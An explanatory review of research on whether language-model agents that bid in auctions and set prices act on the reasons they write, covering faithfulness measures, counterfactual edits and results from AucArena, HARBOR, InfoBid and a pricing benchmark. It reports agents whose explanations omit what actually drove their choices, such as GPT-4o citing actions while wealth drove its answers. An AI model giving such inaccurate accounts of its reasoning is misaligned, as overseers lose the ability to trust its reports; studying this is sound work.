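# Stated reasons and actual decisions in language-model agents that bid, price and compete

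## What it means for a stated reason to be the real one

A language-model agent is software in which a large language model chooses what to do. The model by itself only continues text, by repeatedly producing the next token (a word or part of a word) and adding it to the passage. A programmer turns it into an agent by writing a loop that puts a description of the current situation into the model's prompt, extracts an action from the model's output, carries the action out, and builds the next prompt from the result. Researchers have put such agents into auctions, shops and card games, and the model usually writes reasons alongside each action. Those reasons may be sensible and still have had no influence on what the agent did.

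Whether a stated reason is the real one matters most when an agent does badly and someone wants to know why. *Business Arena* (2026) ran 15 frontier models as sellers in a simulated marketplace. Their mean final net worth ranged from $20,856 to $188,488, and 51% of all runs lost money. Models that finished with similar net worth differed in how reliably they turned their beliefs about the market into coordinated actions. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026), a benchmark in which agents set prices against rivals, lists typical failures: bidding at cost with no margin, giving up, and revising too little after buyers' preferences shift. Reading the agent's stated reasons is the obvious first step in fixing any of these problems, but it helps only if those reasons are the ones behind its decisions.

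### What the agent reads and what it writes

Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, print the prompts they used for simulated auctions. Each bidder gets a name ("Bidder Andy"), the names of the other bidders, the rules of the sale, its own value for the prize and an instruction to maximise its expected profit. When the auction repeats, the prompt also includes a transcript of the agent's past values and bids, whether it won, the price, its profit, and every bid from the earlier rounds. The model must then answer in two labelled parts, a plan of at most 100 words followed by a numerical bid. A program takes the bid and ignores the plan. Experimenters need a procedure like this, usually called the readout, to get the final choice from the model's output.

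Two auction formats come up often in this research. In a first-price auction, each bidder submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays what they bid. In an ascending auction, bidders openly raise their offers until nobody will go higher, and the highest bidder wins and pays their final offer.

The plan and the bid come out of a single process. Every token that the model writes becomes part of the passage from which it predicts the next one, and when it gets to the bid it predicts that in the same way. Write X for the prompt, R for the written reasoning and A for the action. In the notation of *Unveiling and Causalizing CoT* (2025), slightly simplified, the probability of a given piece of reasoning followed by a given action is

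p(R, A | X) = p(R | X) × p(A | X, R)

The first factor is the chance that the model writes the reasoning R after the prompt X. The second is the chance that it then takes this action, given both X and R. Because the second factor also depends on X, the formula allows the model to base its bid on the prompt alone, without using R.

R is the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the text a model writes before it answers or acts. Older models wrote one when the prompt told them to think step by step. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 write one without being told to, but *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) finds no obvious difference in structure between reasoning models and ordinary chat models. They differ in training, so the formula covers both.

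### An invented bidder and the five links

Suppose an agent has a budget of 60 left to spend and is bidding on an item worth 50 to it. Its prompt contains both figures and the rival history, a record of competitors' past bids. Its only rival stopped at 38, 41 and 40 in the last three sales. The agent writes, "I have 60 left and this rival tends to stop around 40, so I will bid 42," and then bids 42. If it wins at that price, it makes a profit of 8.

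Five links connect what this agent reads to what it does: the facts in the prompt; the model's estimate of what it has to guess, here the point at which the rival will stop this time; the written reasoning; the stated conclusion, which is the action the agent writes that it will take; and the action itself, which is the number that reaches the auction program.

Any of them can go wrong while the others hold. The facts may be wrong from the start. *Put Your Money Where Your Mouth Is* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) describes an auction simulator in which agents work from a running summary of budget, profit and items won, because the full log would not fit in the prompt, and the models make mistakes when they update it. A summary that wrongly put our bidder's budget at 30 would spoil every later step. Even with the right facts, the model may estimate poorly, expecting 45 from a rival whose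 three results average just under 40. The written reasoning may also not match the estimate the model uses, as when it writes "around 40" while some other figure inside the network steers the bid. Researchers look for this with probes, which are simple statistical models trained to read a quantity from a network's internal activations. The stated conclusion may not follow from the reasoning, as when the agent works out that 42 would win with 8 to spare and then announces 48. Finally, the text may end on 42 while the action field holds 45.

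Someone with the full transcript can catch a wrong budget, a conclusion that does not follow, or a bid that differs from the announced one. They cannot see the estimate, however, and a transcript can read smoothly even if it leaves out the figure that mattered.

### Faithful and plausible

A stated justification is any text in which an agent gives reasons for an action. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is whether such a text convinces its readers, from faithfulness, which is whether it accurately represents the process that led to the decision.

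Our bidder's sentence is very plausible, though its mention of the budget is a little odd. No sensible bid for an item worth 50 would exceed a budget of 60, so the budget should not affect this bid unless the agent is saving for later sales. Few readers would notice this, because they expect a bidder to mention a budget.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. A person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's process would already understand the model and would not need the explanation, so human judges end up rating plausibility instead. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with it because the nicer-looking explanations accompany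 the correct answers, but the highlighting has nothing to do with how the system decides. Their worst case is a judge who reads a model's prediction that someone will reoffend and mistakes a convincing but unfaithful explanation for the model's actual reasons.

They also argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation approximates the process behind a decision and so loses information, and a determined critic can always find some input on which the explanation and the process differ. They argue that it is better to ask how faithful an explanation is, for which task and over which range of inputs. This approach suits bidding agents because what an agent writes about its budget may accurately describe its decisions when money is short but play no part in them when money is plentiful.

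The word "faithful" also has another meaning, which causes confusion. Wang and colleagues point out that research on hallucination often calls an output faithful when it sticks to the input. "I have 60 left" is faithful in this sense because the prompt gives 60, but the 60 may have played no part in the bid.

### Before the act, after it, and to someone else

Stated reasons can help cause an action only if the model writes them before it acts. They are then part of the text from which the model predicts the action, but they still may not influence it. Wang and colleagues describe a finding by Lanham and colleagues that in some cases the model first determines its answer and then writes steps that lead up to it.

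A rationale written after a bid cannot have caused it. If the program asks our bidder why it bid 42 after the bid is in, the model writes its reply from text that already contains the bid. The reply may be correct, but a model that has learned from human explanations can supply a good reason for 42 whether or not that reason influenced the bid. Jacovi and Goldberg see no guarantee that a component that learns to write explanations this way will write faithful ones. In Chen and colleagues' simulator, agents reason privately before they bid publicly, and the experimenters can also ask them afterwards why they decided as they did.

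When an agent reports its reasons to someone else, whether its owner, the auctioneer or a rival, it may choose what to say for its effect on the listener. In the negotiation benchmarks that *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* reviews, agents play by exchanging messages, so a message about one's reasons is itself a move. If our bidder told its rival "I can go all the way to 60," it might be trying to scare the rival off, so the statement would be weak evidence of how it arrived at 42.

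Psychologists have found a similar problem in people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four pairs of nylon stockings, which were identical. The passers-by chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied that it had influenced them when the interviewer asked about it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people answer such questions from theories they already hold about what usually causes what, so their reports are correct when the true cause happens to be a plausible one. They conceded that they had chosen situations where they expected people to be wrong, that some may have denied the effect to avoid looking silly, and that people might do better with coaching or if interrupted during the process. Their subjects also explained their choices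 afterwards, whereas a bidding agent states its plan before it bids.

### Agreement and cause

A bidding agent's written reasoning can agree with its bid without having produced it. If the text ends on 42 and the bid is 42, a reader can see that the two agree. Whether the reasoning, or the facts it cites, produced the bid depends on what the agent would have done if the text or the facts had been different, and reading alone cannot show that.

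*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) tests both claims together. To measure stance consistency, it checks whether the reasoning, any explanation and the answer keep to the same position or openly justify a change. To measure causal influence, it plants a flawed argument for a different answer at the start of the model's reasoning and checks whether the reasoning or the answer changes. On 7,186 problems from mathematics, code, law and other fields, twelve open models failed the combined test in 49.7% of the cases scored. Most of the failures arose after the planted argument, when the answer no longer matched the text, and inconsistency was comparatively rare in undisturbed outputs. The 49.7% figure therefore does not estimate how often models misreport their reasoning under ordinary conditions.

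Studies disagree on whether training a model to reason makes its text more faithful. Han and colleagues compared versions of the same model and found that adding reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers to ordinary fine-tuning lowered the score from 60.05% to 46.32% in one family and from 61.38% to 50.93% in another. The survey by Wang and colleagues cites several studies in which models with this kind of training were more faithful than models without it. Some of those studies instead measured whether a model admits to using a hint that the experimenters slipped into the question. A model could easily do well on that test but fail to stay coherent after a planted argument.

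A model's stated reasoning and its answer can agree with no causal link between them if the prompt produces each separately. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, call this structure a common cause. Other possible structures include a causal chain, in which the prompt produces the reasoning and the reasoning alone produces the answer, and a full connection, in which the answer depends on both the prompt and the reasoning.

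In experiments on GPT-3.5, the model's answers depended on its written steps in one task but not in another. It added long numbers correctly 78.2% of the time when it worked from its own steps. Accuracy hardly changed when the researchers replaced digits in those steps at random (76.4%) or supplied perfect steps (76.8%). Rewording the instructions while keeping the steps the same cut it to 53.2%, and a hint at a wrong answer cut it to 22.8%. So the sums came from the prompt rather than the written steps. On school word problems, corrupted steps cut accuracy from 74.2% to 1.8%, while changes to the instructions made almost no difference. In both tasks, a reader would have seen orderly steps followed by an answer. GPT-3.5 is an old model and addition is not bidding, so the percentages do not carry over to current agents, but their stated reasons could also drive their decisions in some tasks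 and not in others.

Something similar may be happening in auctions. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) collects 21,990 bidding plans from four families of models, many of them for second-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. In the standard theory of sealed-bid auctions, bidders in this format should bid their full value, since a lower bid leaves the price unchanged and only risks losing the item. Bidding below value makes sense in a first-price auction, where the winner pays their own bid. With n bidders whose values are spread evenly from zero upwards, the equilibrium bid there is (n − 1)/n of one's value, or 80% with five bidders. Yet the most common plan in the second-price auctions was to "bid just below my value to keep a profit margin." Roughly 40% of the plans from these auctions exactly duplicated another plan by the same model under the same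 conditions, which looks more like recitation than calculation.

Shah and colleagues found that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama-3-8B mostly bid below value in second-price auctions. A stated plan to bid below value agrees with a low bid, but that agreement fits two explanations equally well. The plan may lower the bid. Or a habit from training, where texts about first-price bidding may well be more common, may produce both the plan and the low bid, in which case the bid would be just as low without the plan.

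For our bidder, "the stated reason was the real one" can mean that the fact it cited affected the bid, or that the written sentence did. The rival's record might produce both the sentence about the rival and the bid of 42, so that the agent would bid the same with the sentence deleted. The sentence would then correctly report what mattered without affecting the bid. If a model instead miscopies its budget as 41 and bids 41 for that reason, it has acted on its own text rather than on the budget in the prompt.

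To tell these apart, researchers use counterfactual tests, in which they change one fact or one piece of reasoning, hold the rest fixed and see whether the decision changes. Changing the budget or the rival's record tests whether the facts the agent cites affect its bid. It does not show whether they affect the bid through the written reasoning, because the model will usually write new reasoning about the new facts. To test that, the experimenter has to leave the prompt alone and rewrite the reasoning. In both tests, a model that samples its words may bid 42 on one run and 44 on the next from the same prompt, so each version needs enough runs to distinguish a real shift from random variation.

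## Auction agents that plan around a budget and watch their rivals

An experimenter can check some of what a bidding agent writes without rerunning anything. If the agent writes that it has $15,000 left, the experimenter can compare that figure with the auction program's record. Chen and colleagues built this check into AucArena, the auction simulator they first posted in October 2023. Their revised results of April 2024 cover GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and other models that are now several generations old, but the design is still useful because it keeps separate records of each agent's beliefs, plans and bids.

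### One item, from the plan to the revised plan

In the standard game, three agents compete for ten invented items, which an auctioneer sells one at a time in an ascending auction. Starting prices run from $1,000 to $5,000, and every item has a true resale value of twice its starting price. The agents do not know this and work from an estimate 10% above the true value, so an agent that trusts its estimate can win an item and lose money on it.

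Before the sale, the agent reads its budget and the list of items, writes a strategy, and rates each item's priority from 1 to 3. A 3 is a top priority, a 2 is worth bidding on if the budget allows, and a 1 is an item to consider giving up to save money.

One of the published logs shows a GPT-4 agent deciding whether to bid on "Contraption I", which started at $1,000. The bidding prompt included the agent's plan and an instruction to give its reasons before deciding. The agent wrote that its estimate of $2,200 left a possible margin of $1,200, that it had won nothing yet and still had its full $20,000, and that later items might offer more profit. It added that a bid might deter rivals later on, while a bidding war would reduce the margin, and then it bid $1,050.

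Suppose both rivals drop out at that point. The agent pays $1,050 and the auctioneer announces the true value of $2,000, so the profit is $950, not the $1,150 that the estimate implied. The agent must now update its beliefs by writing out its remaining budget ($18,950) and every bidder's profit and winning bids so far. The auctioneer, a rule-based program, corrects any errors. With the corrected version in its prompt, the agent reviews its strategy and writes new priorities for the remaining items.

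### Whether the stated budget is true

Chen and colleagues counted three kinds of error: illegal bids (too low, or beyond the budget), wrong beliefs about the agent's own money and winnings, and wrong beliefs about the other bidders. The error rate is F/(C + F), where F is the number of failures and C is the number of correct actions. GPT-4 had the lowest rate, at 0.21%. The other models made more factual errors, which the researchers attributed to weaker arithmetic and a weaker grasp of context. LLaMA-2-13b made no illegal bids, but only because it withdrew from every item.

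The belief checks test whether the agent can keep track of the facts its decisions start from, and GPT-4 could. But they can't show how a wrong figure would have affected a bid, because the auctioneer corrected each error before the next item came up.

A true statement about the budget also does not show that the budget determined the bid. The GPT-4 agent correctly wrote that it had $20,000 when it was bidding $1,050, but it could have made the same bid with $5,000 left and correctly reported that amount instead.

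In a worse case, a GPT-3.5-Turbo agent withdrew from the bidding for "Equipment E", which started at $5,000 and which the agent valued at $11,000. It said its remaining $15,000 was "not sufficient to make a competitive bid", but it could have paid its full estimate and had $4,000 left. Even if the $15,000 figure was correct, the agent's conclusion does not follow from it, and checking the agent's accounts would not reveal the mistake.

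Money may not have been the reason for such withdrawals. Chen and colleagues ran the auction with budgets of $10,000, $20,000 and $40,000. GPT-4 competed harder for the expensive items when it had more to spend. GPT-3.5-Turbo bid about equally often on every item under all three budgets, placing a few bids and then withdrawing. In separate games against human players, with $20,000 to spend, it won on average between 0.5 and 1.3 of the ten items.

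This comparison is suggestive, but the rivals also had more money in the richer auctions, so GPT-4 may have been responding to their bids rather than to its own balance. Separating the two explanations would require a counterfactual test that changes only one agent's budget.

### Whether the bids follow the plan

Chen and colleagues also used the priorities to compare what an agent plans with what it later does. They correlated each item's priority with the number of bids the agent placed on it and with whether the agent won it. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when items that rank high on one measure also rank high on the other. They calculated the correlations first with the priorities from the opening plan, then with the latest priorities, written just before bidding on the item began.

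| Model | Opening priority and bids | Opening priority and wins | Latest priority and bids | Latest priority and wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Mixtral-8x7b | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Mistral-7b | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

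The two GPT-4 models followed their latest priorities fairly closely and their opening ones much less. GPT-3.5-Turbo's bids had little to do with either.

These figures are a rough test of whether agents act on their stated conclusions, because priorities are conditional. An agent with plenty of money can bid on an item it marked 1 without contradicting itself, since a 1 only means it should consider giving the item up if it needs to save. Wins are an even rougher test, because they also depend on how high rivals bid.

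Even a high correlation may reflect a common cause. Expensive items offer more profit in this auction, so a high starting price could lead the model both to write a 3 and to keep bidding. The prompt also tells the agent to bid according to its plan, so the plan likely has some influence on the bids, but the instruction doesn't show how much.

An experiment in which three copies of the same model competed gives better evidence that the plans mattered. One copy made a plan and revised it, one kept its opening plan throughout, and one had no plan. The copy that revised its plan generally did best. The one that kept its opening plan sometimes did worse than the one with no plan, especially with $40,000 to spend, when bidding greedily works well. So having a plan affected how well the agents did, but removing the whole plan cannot show whether any particular reason in it changed a bid.

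### What agents write about their rivals

AucArena tests an agent's beliefs about other bidders only on their profits and winning bids, so an agent can get all of these right and still be unable to predict when a rival will stop bidding.

In *HARBOR*, Jiang, Xiong and Liu (2025) graded something closer to that estimate. They adapted AucArena's prompts to house auctions and gave agents personas, such as first-time buyer or urban dweller, that made them favour certain houses. One agent also keeps a memory of how its rivals have bid. After each sale, it gives every rival a weight between −1 and 1 on each of ten personas.

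The experimenters know the true persona, so they can turn the weights into probabilities and score them. For a rival with a single persona, their measure (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) equals −ln p, where p is the probability the agent gave to the right one. A perfect guess scores 0, and spreading the guess evenly over ten personas scores −ln 0.1, or about 2.30. The agent's guesses improved when more of the houses on sale suited its rivals' personas and got worse when five or more bidders took part.

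The agent then chooses one of six actions, each with a predefined reason, such as raising the bid to drain a competitor's budget or quitting to save money for better items. In one printed example, it decides to push up the price of a house to drain the budget of a rival that it rates 0.8 for urban dweller and 0.5 for first-time buyer. It writes that the house "perfectly matches these preferences", but the description calls the house suburban, so it fits only the lower-rated preference, first-time buyer.

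The agent seemed to earn more when it knew about its rivals. It earned 23.45% of the maximum possible profit without any profile of its rivals, 26.18% when the prompt gave it their true personas, and 35.81% when the prompt also included the six actions and some tactical advice. It earned 32.54% with the actions, the advice and personas it had inferred itself. But Jiang and colleagues did not test the actions and advice without the profiles, so most of the gain could have come from the advice. For example, an agent told never to let competitors win cheaply may bid up the price against any rival, regardless of its persona.

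Agents' explanations can also leave out their rivals altogether. *InfoBid* (Yin, 2025) put ten GPT-4o bidders into one-off second-price auctions with no budget and no rival history. Each bidder had a value between 0 and 1, and the auctioneer told it the exact value, only whether the value was in the high or low tier, the tier and its average value, or nothing. The bidders' explanations never mentioned what other bidders might value or do.

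In a second-price auction, bidders should bid their own value. When bidders knew their exact value, or nothing about it, they always bid the value they reported as their estimate. But bidders who knew only that they were in the high tier tended to bid below their estimates, and those who knew only that they were in the low tier tended to bid above theirs. Telling bidders their tier's average reduced both effects.

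Yin attributes the pattern to social comparison, in which high-tier bidders expect tough competition and bid cautiously, while low-tier bidders see a chance and bid aggressively. If so, the bidders' explanations omit the rivals that influenced their bids. It is hard to be confident of this. The prompt asked for the bid first, then the estimated value, then the explanation, so a model that kept to this order had already bid when it wrote its estimate. The gap between bid and estimate might also come from uncertainty about the value. One bidder put its value at about 0.7, wrote that the best strategy is to bid one's true value, and reported a bid of 0.661, the average of its tier, because it could not be sure of the value. Such mismatches are easier to score in experiments where agents first calculate the profit from each bid on a menu.

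### Notes that agents keep for themselves

*Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* studies these questions with 2026 models in a market where the agent sells. A language-model merchant and three simple pricing programs compete for 24 customers over about 80 rounds. Each offer has a price and a level from 0 to 4 on each of three attributes, A, B and C. The customer takes the offer whose value to them exceeds its price by the most. The merchant has no spending budget, but it is not allowed to price below cost.

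Before it bids, the agent can look up its own costs, its finances, its notes on the customer and its overall strategy. It cannot see what customers value, what rivals' products cost or what rivals are about to offer. Afterwards it learns only who won, with which product and at what price, so its history of rivals contains only their winning offers.

The agent writes a reason with every bid, updates its notes on each customer after every sale, and rewrites its strategy once a round. The required format puts the reason after the price, so the reason can influence only later prices. The system passes the reason to the step that rewrites the strategy, and the agent can consult both the strategy and the customer notes in the next round.

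Some of the models also think before they answer, and the providers hide most or all of that text. Thinking can greatly affect profit. GPT-5.4 earned $266 with thinking effort set to none and $1,936 with it set to high. But Claude Opus 4.6 earned $2,976 at its best thinking setting and $2,769 with thinking off, which was still among the highest profits in the test. Without thinking, it gave its price before its reasons, so the notes from earlier rounds were the main written reasoning it could have used to choose the price.

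The strategy notes fall into three styles. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote short notes built around a hypothesis. In one run, its whole strategy for round 31 was to keep 23 winning offers unchanged and try a slightly cheaper product on the one customer it was losing. Opus 4.6 kept a ledger with a product and a price for each customer, headed with an instruction to change nothing. xAI's Grok 4.1 Reasoning dropped customers from its strategy, and by round 40 of one run it was actively pricing for only 8 of the 24.

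The styles do not closely match profit, since Gemini and Opus 4.6 both finished near the top despite their different styles. The researchers also describe their analysis of the styles as qualitative. A ledger like Opus 4.6's is at least easy to audit, because it records a price that anyone can compare with the next bid.

### A false belief about rivals

Between rounds 31 and 40, half the customers swap their preferences for two of the attributes without warning. In 30 of the first 34 rounds, one customer had bought a product from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with A at level 4, B at 0 and C at 3 for $85. In round 35 the same offer lost. Sonnet called the loss an anomaly and cut its price by a dollar. After five straight losses, it wrote that its competitors appeared to have lower base costs, which let them charge $76 or $77. It went back to the old product at the lowest price it could charge and lost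 all 35 of the later rounds that the researchers counted.

The claim about rivals was false, as the market rules in *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* show. Every merchant has the same base cost of $70. Each rival specialises in one attribute and can supply its top level for another $4.80, so a price of $76 or $77 leaves it a small margin. Sonnet's product cost $83.50 to make. The change was in the customer, who now valued B the way they had valued A. Sonnet could have swapped its product's levels of A and B at no extra cost and given the customer the same value as before.

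Sonnet had to guess the second link in the chain and guessed wrong, and its later bids were consistent with that mistake. A merchant that blames its rivals' costs would cut its price and leave the product alone. Since Sonnet could read its earlier notes before each new bid, the false belief may well have kept it bidding that way. But it had already cut the price and kept the product before it wrote anything about rivals' costs, so it may equally have come up with the belief to explain what it was already doing.

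### Bids at cost

Sometimes a merchant offers the plainest product, with all three attributes at 0, for the $70 it costs to make, so the bid earns nothing even if it wins. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* sorts these bids by the intention in the accompanying text: giving up on the customer ("forfeit"), gathering information ("explore"), setting a minimum price to avoid losses ("strategic"), or noting that the margin is too low without mentioning giving up ("unprofitable").

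| Model | Bids at cost | Forfeit | Explore | Strategic | Unprofitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1,756 | 32% | 7% | 45% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 934 | 59% | 1% | 41% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Reasoning | 484 | 6% | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Grok 4.1, non-reasoning | 188 | 7% | 60% | 4% | 3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83 | 2% | 18% | 6% | 39% |

A sizable share of the bids by the Grok models and GPT-5.4 fit none of the four labels. The paper's main text gives Opus 4.7's strategic share as 32%, but the table lists that figure as its share of forfeits. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro never made such a bid.

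The researchers conclude that the same act means different things for different models. They may be right, but the labels come from text that follows the price, and the act alone cannot confirm them. The strategic reason is especially weak if "losses" means losing money. Merchants are not allowed to price below cost, so no bid can lose money. A price of $71 would have been just as safe and would have earned a dollar if it won.

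The agent's next bids would be better evidence of its intention. An agent that is exploring should use what it learns to try different bids, while one that has given up should keep making the same bid. Grok 4.1 Reasoning is the puzzling case, because its text mostly describes exploration but its strategy drops two-thirds of the customers, so its bids for them default to the plain product at cost. Sixteen abandoned customers would produce 48 such bids in three rounds, which is roughly the model's average for an entire run. Either it soon went back to those customers, or the count leaves out many of its default bids.

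## Changing the budget or the rival's record to see whether the bid moves

When an agent cites its budget as a reason for a bid, the stated reason implies that a different budget could have led to a different bid. A counterfactual test can check this if it changes only that agent's budget. In Chen and colleagues' auctions, by contrast, every bidder's budget rose together.

A single decision is easier to test than a whole auction. If the experimenter changes an agent's budget before the first sale, the agent may win different items, and by the fifth sale its prompt will differ in many ways. The experimenter can avoid this by saving the exact prompt behind one bid and rerunning it with one edit.

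### The test on the invented bidder

Our bidder had 60 left, and its rival had stopped at 38, 41 and 40. It cited both facts and bid 42. Suppose an experimenter runs the same prompt 30 times and gets an average bid of 42.0, with a standard deviation of 3. The experimenter then runs two edited prompts 30 times each. One raises the budget to 200, and the other lowers every figure in the rival's record by 10. All numbers in this example are invented.

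Two averages of 30 bids will usually differ a little even if the edit had no effect. The standard error gives the typical size of these chance differences. With a standard deviation of s and n bids in each condition, it is

SE = s × √(2/n) = 3 × √(2/30) ≈ 0.77

A difference of more than about two standard errors, or 1.5 here, is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Prompt (invented results) | Mean bid | Change | Change in standard errors |
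|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.0 | – | – |
| Budget raised from 60 to 200 | 42.4 | +0.4 | 0.5 |
| Rival's record lowered to 28, 31 and 30 | 33.0 | −9.0 | 11.6 |

The rival's record affects the bid. When the record falls by 10, the bid falls by 9, about what a reader of the agent's plan would expect.

The rise of 0.4 could easily be chance, since the results are compatible with a true change of anything from about −1.1 to +1.9. The budget may still have an effect, but even a rise of 1.9 would be tiny for an agent whose money had more than tripled. Telling a real rise of 0.4 from chance would take at least 450 bids per condition, which would cut the standard error to 0.2.

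Bidding 42 with a budget of either 60 or 200 does not show that the agent's remark about its budget was false. An agent that checks only whether it can afford its bid would bid the same in both cases, because either budget covers 42.

Lowering the budget to 45 is a better test. The agent can still afford to bid 42, but winning would leave it with 3 instead of 18. If the mean bid falls to 38, a drop of more than five standard errors, the agent takes its remaining money into account. In that case, its remark cited a real consideration, though not a decisive one when it had 60. If the mean stays near 42, the budget makes no difference as long as the agent can afford the bid, and the remark misled anyone who took it as a reason for bidding 42 rather than 46.

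A small fall in the mean bid would be hard to interpret, because the new budget could cause one even if the agent had no interest in saving money. If the original bids followed a bell curve, about one in six would have been above 45, which the new budget rules out. Lowering those bids to 45 would reduce the mean by about 0.25, and redrawing them until they were legal would reduce it by about 0.9. A budget of 35 would make this problem worse, because the agent would have to bid less just to follow the rules.

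### Backup reasons

An edit can also leave the bid unchanged because the agent has another reason to bid the same amount. Suppose the prompt also mentions that similar items usually sell for 41. If the experimenter deletes the rival's record, the agent may rely on the usual price and still bid 42. If the experimenter deletes the usual price instead, the agent may rely on the rival's record and again bid 42. From these two tests, the experimenter could conclude that neither fact matters. Only deleting both would show that the bid depends on having at least one of them.

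In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) set a rule for counting such cases. They give a model a question along with information that points to an answer, such as a user's suggestion or a retrieved passage, and then ask the question four more times without it. The information is influential if the model gives the suggested answer with it and at most once in the four attempts without it. If the model gives that answer at least three times without it, the information is non-influential, even if it reinforced the answer. Under this rule, neither the rival's record nor the usual price would count as influential.

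The rule makes sense for their purpose. A user who suggests an answer and gets agreement wants to know whether the model would have given that answer anyway, because otherwise its agreement adds no evidence. Someone trying to repair a bidding agent also needs to know about backup reasons, because they will start to affect the bid as soon as the main reason is gone. Replacing a fact can help. If the rival's record is lowered to around 30 while the usual price stays at 41, the two figures support different bids, and the agent's choice shows which one it follows.

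### Edits that change too much

Lowering the rival's record by 10 suggests that the rival will stop earlier, but it may also make prices in general look lower, or pull the bid down simply because the prompt now contains several numbers near 30. To check, the experimenter could restore the rival's real record and attribute the low figures to a bidder who is not taking part in this sale. If the mean bid still falls to 33, the agent is not really responding to what its rival tends to do.

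Budgets are also hard to edit cleanly. If the prompt says the agent started with 100 and lists purchases worth 40, changing the remaining budget from 60 to 45 contradicts those figures. Changing the purchases to match would fix the arithmetic but also change the agent's history. Every edit may have side effects, so it helps to run several edits whose side effects differ.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automates this process. A language model looks for odd responses from another model, tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt and samples 30 responses to each. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, apparently because the function's inputs had the misleading names "max" and "min". When the inputs were renamed "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 responses.

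Before using these experiments to evaluate explanations, Karvonen and colleagues filtered out edits that changed several things at once. They also removed unstable behaviour, such as a story's hero changing from Sarah to Anna after a trivial rewording. The same instability could affect a bidding test, and the standard error would not reflect it because it measures only the variation between runs of one prompt. The experimenter should therefore also reword the prompt without changing any facts. If that alone moves the mean bid by 2, a shift of 2 after a change of budget is little evidence that the budget affected the bid.

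Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, raise two more objections to the usual edits. First, automatic edits can produce unnatural prompts. The team applied an earlier method to records of breast cancer patients, for example, and got cases that made no medical sense. Second, most methods change only one thing at a time, so they can miss facts that matter in combination. Our bidder might save money only when its rival looks strong, in which case cutting the budget would have no effect when the rival's record is low.

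Their solution is to compare real records that differ in at most two features. An experimenter with logs from many auctions could similarly take the edited budgets and rival histories from situations that actually occurred. A budget of 200 might be a poor choice if no bidder in the logs ever had more than 80.

### Comparing effects with explanations

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, used this kind of experiment to score a model's explanations, with multiple-choice questions rather than auctions. They divided the situation described in each question into concepts, such as the ages of two job candidates. They then measured how much each concept affected the model's answers and how often it appeared in the model's explanations.

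The causal effect of a concept C in a question x is

CE(x, C) = average over c′ of D[ P(Y | x with C changed to c′) ‖ P(Y | x) ]

Y is the model's answer, and c′ is each alternative value of the concept. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Jiang and colleagues used to score guesses about rivals. Here D measures how far the edit moves the answer probabilities. If an agent bids 90% of the time and passes 10% of the time, and an edit makes the two equally likely, the effect is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51.

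The effect that the explanations imply is simply how often they treat the concept as an influence, averaged over the original question and the edited ones:

EE(x, C) = average over c of P(explanation cites C | x with C set to c)

For each question, the faithfulness of the explanations is the Pearson correlation between CE and EE across the question's concepts. It is high when the model cites influential concepts often and unimportant ones rarely. A dataset's score is the average over its questions.

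Matton and colleagues took 30 questions from a test of social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. GPT-4o listed the concepts and wrote the edited questions, and each model answered every version 50 times. Because most questions have only a few concepts, the researchers used a statistical model that pools information across questions. It gave these scores, with 90% intervals in brackets:

| Model | Social-bias questions | Medical questions |
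|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals overlap so much that the ranking of the models is uncertain, but the individual questions are more informative. In one, two men are helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements while the rich man checks the oven, and the question is which of them is generally incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that this could not be determined. Its explanations always cited the men's actions and never their wealth. But changing the actions had an effect of only 0.03, while changing or removing the men's wealth had an effect of 0.64. Without the information about wealth, GPT-4o often chose the man who asked for help.

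Matton and colleagues suspect that safety training makes the model reluctant to judge people when a question mentions their social group, and that the model's explanations omit this reluctance. GPT-4o scored −0.34 on the question. The question's three concepts alone would give a correlation of about −0.5, but the pooling pulls each score towards the average.

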